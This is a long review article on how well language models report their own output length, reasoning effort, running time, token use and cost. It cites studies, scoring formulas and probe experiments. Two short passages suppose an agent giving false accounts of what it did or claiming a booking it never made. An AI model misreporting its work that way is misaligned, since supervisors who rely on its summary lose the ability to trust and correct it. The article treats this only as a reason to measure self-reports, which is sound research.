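# How accurately language models report their own operational facts and resource use

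## What a model can know about its own running, and how its reports are scored

A user can ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, how long its next answer will be or how many files it read before giving the last one. The model's reply is a self-report. These self-reports concern operational facts, which are facts about the model's own running that somebody can check against a record or an outcome, such as how much text it produced. Much else that models say about themselves, such as whether they enjoy their work, can't be checked this way.

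*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces one run step by step. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a problem that users had reported in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It planned, read a test file, wrote a script to reproduce the fault, wrote and ran further tests, deleted its temporary files and, in round 31, produced a summary of the fix. Whoever paid for the run might have wanted to know beforehand how long it would take and what it would cost. Halfway through, they might have wanted to know how much room the agent had left, and at the end, how sure it was that the repair worked and whether it had really run the tests. Each question has an answer outside the model, in a clock, a bill, a test suite or a log.

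### Tokens, reasoning and the agent loop

Models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The count depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than those of older Claude models. A model that used the older ratio would therefore underestimate its token count by nearly a quarter.

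A model generates its output one token at a time, each based on the text so far. No counter stores the length of an answer when the answer begins, because the length depends on the tokens still to come. The model's internal state may still contain information that predicts the length, which researchers can measure. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning tokens are often hidden from the user, who usually pays for them at the output rate. In a sample record from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning. The visible reply accounts for the other 162, so a reader who saw only the reply would miss 86% of the output.

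Developers use an effort setting to adjust how much a model reasons. The setting runs from "none" to "xhigh" on some OpenAI models and from "low" to "max" on Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a model at a low setting still reasons if the problem is hard enough.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that, besides the conversation a user sees, the window includes instructions, tool descriptions, images, tool results and the answer being written, along with any reasoning. The newest Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and older ones have 200,000.

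On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes it as having no loop and no memory between calls. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model asks to run a command, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole extended prompt back. This repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

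One consequence catches out people as well as models: context usage and token consumption are different quantities. Suppose the first prompt holds 10,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000. By the thirtieth call the prompt holds 39,000 tokens, and that is how full the window is. But the harness has sent the early text thirty times over, and total input has reached 735,000 tokens. An agent that judged its consumption by the length of the conversation in front of it would be wrong by a factor of almost nineteen. (Providers usually charge less for the repeated part, so the bill grows more slowly than the count.)

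### What reaches the model and what stays outside

A model works from what it learned in training and the text in its context. That text routinely includes some operational facts. Codex, for example, begins each conversation with a description of the agent's permissions, working directory and command shell, so a model only has to read this description to name its working directory correctly.

Counts and times mostly do not reach the model directly. After each request, the provider returns a usage record to the harness, the program that made the call. Google's *Understand and count tokens* lists separate figures for input, output, thinking, cached content and tool use. The model receives these numbers only if the harness copies them into the next prompt. The model has even less access to its speed, because the prompt contains no information about what it is running on. Garikaparthi (2026),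 in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 through a remote service and 20 on a consumer graphics card.

A harness can supply some of the facts a model lacks. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) put the clock time at the start of every message. Anthropic's service gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the size of their context window at the start of a conversation and, after each tool call, the number of tokens used and remaining. No other Claude model receives those updates.

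| Question | What settles it | What the model normally has |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the answer? | Output count in the usage record | The text so far, without a count |
| How much did it reason? | Count of reasoning tokens | The reasoning text, for as long as it stays in context |
| How full is the context? | Token count of the current request, set against the window | The text itself, without a count |
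| How long did it take? | A clock in the harness | Nothing, unless the harness adds timestamps |
| What did it cost? | Usage record and price list | Nothing direct |
| Did the work succeed? | Tests, or the state of the environment | Results of any checks it ran |
| What did it do? | The transcript of the run | The same transcript, until the harness shortens it |

The qualifications in the last column matter for questions asked late in a conversation. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. For older Claude models, Anthropic's service removes the reasoning from earlier turns. An agent may therefore no longer have access to a record of something it did.

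The records also have weaknesses. For some models in *NatureBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on scientific problems, the logs of output tokens were incomplete, so the researchers estimated the counts at four characters per token. Garikaparthi times a remote model from sending the request to the end of the response, so the "actual" duration includes network delay. A more basic problem for forecasts is that a task has no single true cost. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every problem, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so no forecast from the task description alone could match all four.

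Scoring a model's claim that it finished a task requires checking the outcome as well as the log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, which is true only if the reservation exists in the database.

### Three sources of a correct report

A correct self-report can come about in three quite different ways, and the number alone does not reveal which.

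The simplest way for a model to know a fact about its own running is to read a displayed figure. If the harness has just inserted a line giving 165,000 tokens remaining, a model that repeats the number is accurate, but only while the line is there. A model may also fail to make good use of a figure it can see. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models would look information up again once enough time had passed for it to become outdated, and compared the models' choices with those of human annotators. Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing, which scores 50% on the study's scale. With timestamps, none scored above 65%.

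A model can also infer the answer from visible text and general knowledge. If it knows that 300 words of English make about 400 tokens, it can estimate a token count from the length of a text. It can also guess that debugging a large project will take longer than writing a haiku, because it usually does. Such inferences can pass for self-knowledge until a case breaks the usual pattern. Garikaparthi assembled eleven pairs of tasks in which the task with the harder label finished sooner, and OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two of them. This is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the model judged duration by apparent difficulty.

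The remaining possibility is an internal signal, which is something in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that tracks the quantity and shapes what the model says about it. Only such a signal would give a model privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same information would lack. Bai and colleagues use "privileged access" more loosely, to describe the access that the agent doing the work has to the repository it would explore and the tools it would call. A different model with the same repository and tools could draw on them too, so a forecast based on them counts here as inference.

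To separate these sources, researchers change one and check whether the report changes too. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) gave models conversations with token counts or timestamps, some of the timestamps deliberately misleading, and sorted the models' stated reasons by whether they relied on timing or text length. A model that follows a false timestamp is reading, while one that ignores it and goes by the longer text is inferring. The model's choice is firmer evidence here than its stated reason, which is another self-report.

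### Before, during and after

The evidence a model has for its report depends on when it is asked. A forecast comes before the work, but it can still be informed. Bai and colleagues, for example, let their agents inspect the code and run preliminary commands before giving a figure. A running estimate comes partway through, when the transcript already contains evidence of progress, and a recollection comes after the work is done.

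Requests for running estimates need especially careful wording, because "how many tokens?" can mean the tokens used so far, those still to come or the final total. *TokenCast* (2026) asks for estimates at the start of a task and again as calls begin. Its instructions exclude tokens that finished calls have consumed from the estimate of remaining work, but count text from those calls again whenever a later request includes it.

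We can reasonably expect recollections to be the most accurate of the three when they concern the length of an answer or the list of files read, because the work is over and its text is often still in view. This doesn't apply to time, because a finished answer doesn't show how long it took. Garikaparthi showed GPT-4o its own completed responses and asked how long each had taken to generate. The model's estimates averaged 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds.

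### Scores

Two of the four scores that recur in this literature are the *ratio* and *relative error*. The ratio is the estimate divided by the actual value, so 1 is exact, 0.1 is ten times too low and 10 is ten times too high. Relative error is the size of the miss as a share of the actual value, |estimate − actual| ÷ actual. Both treat high and low misses unequally. An estimate ten times too low has a relative error of 90%, while one ten times too high has a relative error of 900%. The average of the ratios 0.1 and 10 is about 5, even though the two misses are proportionally equal. A few large overestimates can therefore raise the mean enough to hide a general tendency to guess low. When Garikaparthi asked OLMo3-7B, a small open model, to forecast its running time, the mean ratio was 1.48, but the median, which better describes the typical case, was 0.55.

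*Correlation* measures whether estimates rise and fall with the actual values. The usual version, Pearson's, is

r = Σ(e − ē)(a − ā) ÷ √[Σ(e − ē)² × Σ(a − ā)²],

where e is each estimate, a the matching actual value, and ē and ā their averages. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number leaves it unchanged, so it cannot detect an error of scale.

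*Interval coverage* applies when a model gives a range: it is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside. Ranges that a model offers as 90% certain should cover about 90% of cases. Width has to come into the judgement, since a range from one token to ten million would cover nearly everything and help nobody. (Statements of confidence in being right have their own measures, calibration and discrimination.)

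Suppose three answers are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens long. Model A had forecast 100, 200 and 300 tokens, while Model B had forecast 2,000 each time. Each forecast came with a range from 50% to 150% of its value.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2, 1, 0.67 |
| Mean relative error | 90% | 44% |
| Correlation | 1 | Undefined |
| Interval coverage | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

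Model A's guesses correlate perfectly with the true values but are ten times too low. Model B makes the same guess every time. Its guesses are right on average, have half A's relative error and cover every case, but they give no information about which answer is longer. B's correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero when every guess is the same. Someone who knew about A's factor of ten could correct for it, but no similar correction would fix B's guesses.

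Real models show both patterns in milder form. OLMo3-7B's after-the-fact estimates of its running time averaged 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but they had no correlation with actual times across tasks (r = −0.06). Garikaparthi attributes the near-match to coincidence. In Bai and colleagues' study, the agents' token forecasts correlated somewhat with actual use (up to 0.39) but were systematically too low.

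How much each kind of error matters depends on what the report is for. An agent that budgets its own tokens, or a harness that does so for it, needs a forecast of the right scale, because a plan built on a forecast ten times too low uses up its budget a tenth of the way in. Users who want a warning before an expensive job need less precision. Bai and colleagues suggest that a coarse signal of which tasks will be expensive is enough for a provider to ask for approval first. For that purpose, ranking the tasks correctly matters more than predicting the exact figure. When a run contains hundreds of tool calls, a supervisor without time to read them all may rely on the agent's own account of what it did. A low average error rate is little reassurance to that supervisor if the false accounts cluster in the runs where something went wrong.

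## Output length

Length is the easiest operational fact to check because providers already count output tokens for billing. The term also covers several different abilities. A model asked to summarize a report might *forecast* the summary's length before writing it, or *count* the words afterwards. If the user asked for 200 words, the model might *hit the target* without being able to say how long the result was. Its activations might also *carry a signal* from which a researcher could predict the length, even if the model could not state it. Only forecasts and counts are self-reports, but much of the research concerns targets and signals.

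### Why counting is hard

A model receives each token as a single unit and has no direct access to the letters inside it, which is one reason models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Tokens also differ from words, so a model with an exact count of its tokens would still have to convert it to a word count. People rarely describe a text's length in tokens, so training data probably contains few correct token counts.

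The way models generate text also makes counting difficult. A person counting 300 words can keep a running tally, but a model that has to give the total straight away must compute it in a fixed number of steps, with nowhere to write the tally down. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that transformers, the design behind most language models, struggle with exact counting of this kind. A model can instead number the words in its reasoning, but this uses many more tokens. Hitting an exact target is harder still, because an ordinary model cannot go back and revise. Once it has written seven words of an eight-word answer, the next word has to finish the sentence.

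### Counting a finished text

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, report the length of their own texts. The researchers collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports from the models, with requested lengths of 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. All three models did well on short texts, but their errors grew with length, as they did when the researchers asked about words or sentences. Llama was much better at counting words than tokens.

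This test was lenient because the model had the whole text in front of it when it was asked, so it did not have to keep a running tally while writing. Any other model could have counted the same text, so even a perfect score would not have shown privileged access.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, put figures on the decline. They gave more than 30 models passages of 5 to 254 "tokens", by which they meant English words or Chinese and Korean characters, and asked for the exact count. On average the models were right more than 60% of the time below ten words and less than 20% of the time above 75. When the task was to write a sentence of an exact length, accuracy fell from over 60% to under 10% across the same range. (An answer of 119 for a 120-word passage scored zero, so these figures make the models look worse than they would to a user who wants a rough idea.)

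OpenAI's o3 was the only model to avoid the decline, scoring between 80% and 100% at every length in both counting and writing. Its combined score on the two tasks was 94%, against 98% for human volunteers and 20% for GPT-4.1. Zhao and colleagues credit o3's architecture or training. A simpler explanation is that o3 reasons before it answers, which gave it room to number the words one by one, but this is evidently not sufficient, since DeepSeek-R1 also reasons and scored only 52%.

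### Hitting a requested length

Models released in 2026 still miss very short length targets when they cannot reason first. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Their main analysis covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (with its reasoning turned off). When told simply to "Answer using exactly N words", the models complied 49.5% of the time. Their misses were usually small, averaging about 1.4 words, and the mean error across all answers was 0.71 words. When six of the models were allowed any length between 8 and 12 words, they succeeded 89.4% of the time.

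Rephrasing the instruction lowered compliance considerably, to 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N" and 18.7% for "Use no word count except N". Human readers overwhelmingly took all the versions to mean the same thing. A model's ability to count eight words presumably doesn't depend on the phrasing, so these tests also measure how well the model handles the instruction, and a missed target is weak evidence that it can't count.

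Training experiments more directly separate the ability to count words from the ability to control length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four small models only to state how many words a response contained. This barely changed the models' ability to write to a requested length. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 points and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. The researchers then added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close to the target length. Models that had practiced counting beat those trained with reinforcement learning alone by 3.9 points on average. Xiao and colleagues had suggested that a model must track its length accurately to control it, partly because the Qwen3 models that estimated length better also wrote closer to the requested length. The *LARFT* results suggest that learning to count helps a model control length but is not enough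 by itself.

A harness can also count for the model. Xiao and colleagues propose a method in which software pauses the model after each sentence, inserts a short tag with the number of tokens used so far, and lets it continue. The prompt describes the tag as the output of a counting tool. The table gives the average distance from the requested length on the government summaries, without and with the tag.

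| Model | Error in tokens | Answers within 10 tokens | Error in words | Error in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 → 61 | 12% → 21% | 71 → 32 | 15.9 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 → 23 | 15% → 58% | 61 → 21 | 3.8 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 → 34 | 6% → 41% | 33 → 16 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, is an exception to the improvement that Xiao and colleagues call consistent. With the tag, it landed near the target more often, but its average token error rose, so some of its other answers must have missed by more than before. The same thing happened with biographies, where its average error rose from 80 to 93 tokens. One worked example in the prompt reduced the errors to 26 tokens on summaries and 14 on biographies.

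The tag can also hurt the writing. When Qwen3-8B answered general questions, adding the tag barely changed its average error, which was 61 tokens, but lowered the quality score given by another model from 7.8 to 6.8. After Qwen3-8B was trained on answers with the tags already inserted, the error fell to 16 tokens and the score rose to 8.0. This is a practical solution for someone who needs a 300-token summary, but it is little evidence of self-knowledge, because the model is reading the figure from the tag.

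### Forecasting for the server's sake

Much of the work on forecasting output length comes from people who run models for many users at once. A server that processes several requests together has to pad the short answers to match the longest, which wastes computation. If the lengths were known in advance, the server could group requests with answers of similar length. In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* (2023), as Merzouk and colleagues describe it, Zheng, Ren and colleagues had the model estimate the length of its own response and used these self-reports to arrange the batches.

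Later systems have mostly stopped asking. Some use a small separate model that reads the prompt, and others train a predictor on the main model's activations. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, do the latter. As a model reads a prompt, it assigns probabilities to what might come next at each point. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain it is there. The method averages the activations h across the prompt, giving more weight to the uncertain positions:

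w_i = exp(H_i) ÷ Σ exp(H_j), and h = Σ w_i h_i

A small trained network turns the result into probabilities for 20 length ranges, and the forecast is the probability-weighted average of their midpoints. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average error was 103 tokens, compared with 155 when the researchers weighted every position equally. A second version updates the forecast as the model writes the answer. On samples from reinforcement learning, where one prompt can produce answers of very different lengths, this version cut the error from 95 tokens to 81.

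Xie and colleagues also compare their method, which reads the model's activations, with a baseline based on the 2023 work, which asks the model. The baseline misses by 302 tokens on average for the same model, about three times their method's error. The comparison deserves some caution because the baseline's error on the reinforcement learning samples is 197.87 tokens for three different models, an unlikely coincidence. It also omits the simplest baseline, a constant guess for every prompt, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on such a guess.

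The method also forecast the length of GPT-4's answers to within 87 tokens on average and Claude-2's to within 68. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release these models' activations, so the forecasts presumably used activations from a different model reading the same prompts. If so, an outsider can forecast a model's answer length fairly well without privileged access to its internals.

### What the activations contain

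Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of activations, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B). One probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts the total output length T. The other reads them after each token t and predicts the remaining length, T − t. They compared the probes with a baseline that always guesses the dataset's median.

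On ordinary questions, the end-of-prompt probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of the constant guess. Llama's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how much of this improvement requires access to the model.

| Forecast of total length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same guess every time | 58.7 |
| From the prompt's length and vocabulary | 50.5 |
| From the probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
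| From nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The last row is roughly the best that any forecast from the prompt could do, because models choose their words partly at random and answers to the same question vary in length. The probe closes 69% of the gap between the first row and the last. A forecast from the prompt's length and vocabulary, which anyone can see, closes 34%. Simple features of the question therefore account for about half of what the probe achieves, and a better forecast from the text alone might account for more.

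The activations also contain information that arrives during the answer. A countdown from the first forecast can't use that information, and predicting the remaining length afresh from the activations beat it by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the maths problems, the fresh predictions were off by 37 tokens on average, against 44 for the countdown.

The estimate changes most sharply where a model starts to revise its answer. In Qwen3-4B's answers to the maths problems, the word "Wait" occurred 55 times, and the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by an average of 73 when it appeared. At comparable positions elsewhere, the prediction fell by an average of 0.7. The jump could mean that the model represents having more work to do, but the probe may simply have learned that "Wait" tends to come early in long answers. The estimates were also poor at these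 points. In an example from Merzouk and colleagues, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. Of the 55 cases, 53 came from the quarter of answers on which the probe did worst.

The researchers then used the probe to change the length of Llama's answers. As it answered, they pushed its activations at one layer along the direction that the probe associates with a longer remainder, or the opposite way. At moderate strengths, average length ranged from 155 tokens with a downward push to 283 with an upward one, compared with 227 without any push. The strongest pushes gave averages of 111 and 741, but with the upward one, 58% of answers ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Length followed the push in both directions, which makes it less likely that the probe found a mere by-product of the prompt. But the researchers chose the layer and the range after looking at the results,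 and pushes at two earlier layers had erratic effects. They also did not try random directions for comparison, so a push of the same size in another direction might have changed the length too.

Length is easier to see in DiffusionGemma, a Google model that does not write from left to right. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, filling any space after the answer with padding. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single pass it was almost certain that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, although it had not settled on the words. The finished answer took 50 tokens. If p_i is the probability of padding at position i, the expected length is

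E[L] = Σ (1 − p_i)

When the researchers varied the number of sentences requested, this figure tracked the final length closely after one pass and almost perfectly two passes later. These results come from one prompt that set the number of sentences, so the model may have been estimating how long two sentences usually are. Still, a harness could read the expected length directly from such a model's predictions without training a probe or asking for an estimate.

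### From decodable to reportable

None of this shows that a model can report how long its answer will be, because a probe can find an estimate that the model is unable to report. Merzouk and colleagues never ask their models to predict the length, and they leave open whether the models use the estimate that the probe finds.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B that could read the length of the text written so far from as early as the second layer, though the planned length of an answer became readable only around the tenth. Yet the small models studied by Xiao and colleagues misjudged the length of their own texts by more and more as the texts grew. The two studies used different models, and a probe can detect a rough trend without an exact count. But we would expect this pattern if models had information about length but couldn't report it accurately.

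The probes predict how much remains of the response in progress. When a user asks "How long will your answer be?", that response is the reply to the question, perhaps five words long. To forecast properly, the model also has to represent the length of a different response that it hasn't begun.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a test of whether models can predict the first, second or third word of their own answer. Researchers could adapt it by asking a model to predict its answer's length, then getting the answer in a fresh conversation so that the model can't treat its forecast as a target. To count as more than guesses from the question's appearance, Llama's forecasts on the maths problems would need an error below 50.5 tokens, which is the error of predictions based on simple features of the prompt. They would also have to be more accurate than a second model's forecasts, made after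 seeing the same prompts and some of Llama's past answers.

Even an accurate forecast would leave open where the number came from. The decisive test would be to alter the model's activations so that its answer length changes, keep the prompt the same, and see whether its forecast changes too. Suppose an alteration makes answers 20% longer. Researchers would make the same alteration while the model forecasts, and ask it to state the length at the start of its answer, so that the forecast covers text it has yet to write. An outside observer who sees only the prompt would have no reason to change its forecast. If the model's forecasts rose by about 20%, while random alterations of the same size had no such effect and its answers to unrelated numerical questions did not change, we could say that it was reporting something about its own state. Interrupting a model just after it writes "Wait" would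 be less informative, because anyone reading the text could see the word and expect a longer answer. A negative result from altering the activations would be hard to interpret, since the activations that lengthen an answer need not be the ones the model uses to forecast its length.

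## Reasoning effort and elapsed time

When people say they thought hard about a problem, they usually mean they spent a long time on it. For a language model, "How hard did you think?" could refer to four quantities that need not rise together. The *effort setting* is the level a user or developer chose before the model started. The *number of reasoning tokens* is how much the model wrote while working out its answer. *Depth of computation* concerns what happens inside the model as it produces each token. *Elapsed time* is the number of seconds between the request and the end of the reply.

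A model can write a very long chain of reasoning for a problem that requires almost none. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a route, the model had to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* needs a known number of steps for each maze, so the researchers had an exact measure of difficulty. After training on 500,000 mazes, the model found correct routes through 80% of new mazes of the same kind. The researchers then gave it 100 grids with no walls. It produced a valid route for only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

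### Effort settings and the length of reasoning

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the effort level affects how often and how deeply Claude thinks, and at "medium" Claude may skip thinking for simple queries. The default is "high" on most Claude models but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, so users who don't change the setting still can't assume which level applies.

The effect varies with the model and the task. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lengthens its average answer to competition maths problems from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. But in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), moving from low to high effort made almost no difference to the length of two models' reasoning about arithmetic. Length varied far more between tasks than between settings. The study concludes that the setting works more like an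 upper limit than a dial. That conclusion fits easy arithmetic, where longer reasoning is of little use, better than it fits the DeepSeek result.

Stating a token limit in the prompt can have even less effect. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B a limit and asked it to be concise. When they raised the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length of its reasoning on graduate-level science questions rose only from 3,741 to 3,925 tokens. The model stayed within the 512-token limit 1.9% of the time.

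In the maze experiment, longer reasoning reliably indicated a harder problem only for mazes like those in training. On mazes from some other generators, length and difficulty were unrelated, and Palod and colleagues conclude that length mostly reflects how familiar a problem is. Their model was trained only on mazes, by copying search traces, so the result may not carry over to large general-purpose models.

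Evidence from larger models is more favourable. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens models used on each question with the time people took to answer it. (Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation.) Longer questions take longer to read, so the researchers controlled for question length. The remaining correlation was highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

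Models can reason less when problems become very hard. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini grew longer as a puzzle became more complex, up to a point, and then shrank, even though the models were well below their output limits. That point is presumably different for newer models. But a short trace can still mean either that the problem was easy or that the model gave up early, and a user could not tell which from an accurate report of its length.

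### Depth of computation

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose measuring effort inside the model instead. A transformer passes its activations through a stack of layers before it chooses each token. The researchers convert the activations at every layer into a prediction of the next token, and look for the layer at which this prediction comes close to the final one. For token t and layer l, the prediction is

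p_{t,l} = softmax(W_U h_{t,l}),

where h_{t,l} stands for the activations and W_U is the matrix that the model uses at its last layer, L, to turn activations into a score for every possible token. The distance from the final prediction is

D_{t,l} = H((p_{t,L} + p_{t,l}) ÷ 2) − ½H(p_{t,L}) − ½H(p_{t,l}),

where H is entropy, as before. D is zero when the two predictions are identical. A token "settles" at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. If that happens only in roughly the last 15% of the layers (layer 31 or later of GPT-OSS-120B's 36), the researchers call it a *deep-thinking token*. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the whole output.

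Words like "and" and "is" tend to settle early, while tokens that follow a plus or equals sign settle late. In one example, the answer "13" settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it. A trace that keeps restating a result can therefore be long even though most of its tokens settle early.

To test the measure, Chen and colleagues collected 25 answers per question from eight model variants on four maths and science benchmarks. They sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio. Across the groups, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69. When they grouped by token count instead, the correlation averaged −0.59, so longer answers were usually less accurate. Correlations between five group averages look much stronger than correlations between individual answers. There were also exceptions to both patterns. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one maths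 contest, a higher deep-thinking ratio went with lower accuracy (−0.66). For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, longer answers were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks.

The name also overstates what the ratio measures. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so a token whose prediction settles in a late layer uses no more layers than one whose prediction settles early. The ratio describes how late the prediction changes, and the researchers validated it against accuracy, not an independent measure of effort. It is still an interesting target for research on self-reports because the text contains no direct record of it. A model that could report its own ratio better than an observer who had read the same output would show a sign of privileged access.

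### Asking models about their own reasoning

No one seems to have published a study scoring models' answers about how many reasoning tokens they used or which effort setting they are running at. A study of effort settings would have to check whether the prompt states the setting, because a model could then name it by reading it. In the experiments by Carlon and colleagues, for example, the effort setting of the gpt-oss models is part of the context alongside the question.

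The closest evidence comes from forecasts of running time at different levels of reasoning effort. Garikaparthi asked GPT-5 to forecast how long 68 tasks would take and then had it do them. The median forecast was 7.8 times the actual time at minimal effort, 8.9 times at low, 6.1 at medium and 3.8 at high. Garikaparthi's explanation is that the model's forecasts don't account for its reasoning, so longer runs happen to come closer to its overestimates.

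The same study's results for Qwen3-8B don't quite fit this. Thinking mode increased the model's output and running time three- to fivefold. If its forecasts had stayed the same, the median ratio should have fallen from 0.78 to about 0.2. It fell only to 0.59, so the forecasts must have risen too, perhaps two- to fourfold. The model may have allowed for its reasoning, but not enough, or it may simply have given larger numbers in thinking mode. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the model in one mode for forecasting and vary only the mode it uses for the task.

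Another problem is that the reasoning may be gone by the time a user asks about it. A question like "How long did you think about that?" normally arrives as a new turn in the conversation. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers GPT-5.5, says that in a multi-step conversation the service carries over the input and output of each step but discards the reasoning. In that case, the model's input includes a short answer but not the reasoning behind it, so any estimate of how much work preceded the answer is a guess.

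Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4.6 generation describes an older practice of removing reasoning from earlier turns, except while the model was still using tools. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes newer models that can use their earlier reasoning if the harness sends it back. The service ties each block of reasoning to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it, and blocks that remain usable stay in the context. Anthropic applies this check to Claude Fable 5.2 on every account, but to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 only on developer accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anyone who tests a model's recollection of its reasoning therefore needs to record whether the reasoning was still in the context when the question arrived, because the test may otherwise measure how the harness handled the context instead of the model's self-knowledge.

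### Why text alone cannot give the seconds

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* proposes that models treat tokens as units of time. Its formula is

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

A model can in principle estimate the number of tokens from the text, but not the seconds per token. That rate varies with hardware, as described earlier, and Garikaparthi points out that some providers now sell the same model at more than one speed.

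The 200 tokens of code in the earlier example might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, but an estimate based only on the text must be the same for both. The best compromise is about 9 seconds (the square root of 4 × 20), which is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on either machine. More generally, if two machines' speeds differ by a factor of k, any single estimate must be off by a factor of at least √k on one of them. Introspection would not help, because a slow machine performs essentially the same calculations as a fast one and the model's activations contain no record of how long they took. A model that knew its usual speed could estimate well while that speed held, but it would need a clock if the speed changed.

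The experiments in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* remove this difficulty by holding speed constant. The researchers showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers, told them that the same model had written everything at the same speed, and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 92%, and from 93% to 100% when the prompt also gave the token counts. When the researchers added timestamps showing that the *shorter* answer had taken longer, Qwen-2.5-7B was right 13% of the time, while QwQ-32B, which reasons before answering, was right 99% of the time. These models judged text that other models had written, so the results measure how well they infer generation time from what they read, not how well they know their own.

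The same applies to the study's game, in which an agent has to find a bomb before it explodes and every 500 tokens of reasoning use up 5 seconds. QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran out, but the game displayed the remaining seconds at every step.

### Short tasks: four models, 68 forecasts each

The 68 tasks in Garikaparthi's study include coding, from "hello world" to a regular-expression engine, as well as debugging, summaries, stories and factual questions. Most took between 1 and 90 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran remotely, and the two small open models ran on the researcher's own processors.

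| Model | Median forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation | Hard pairs correct, of 26 | Counter-intuitive pairs correct, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 14 | 5 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 12 | 5 |

The study's abstract reports an overshoot of four to seven times the actual duration, but that figure applies only to the two OpenAI models. The typical forecast from each open model was too low, and neither open model's forecasts correlated significantly with the actual times.

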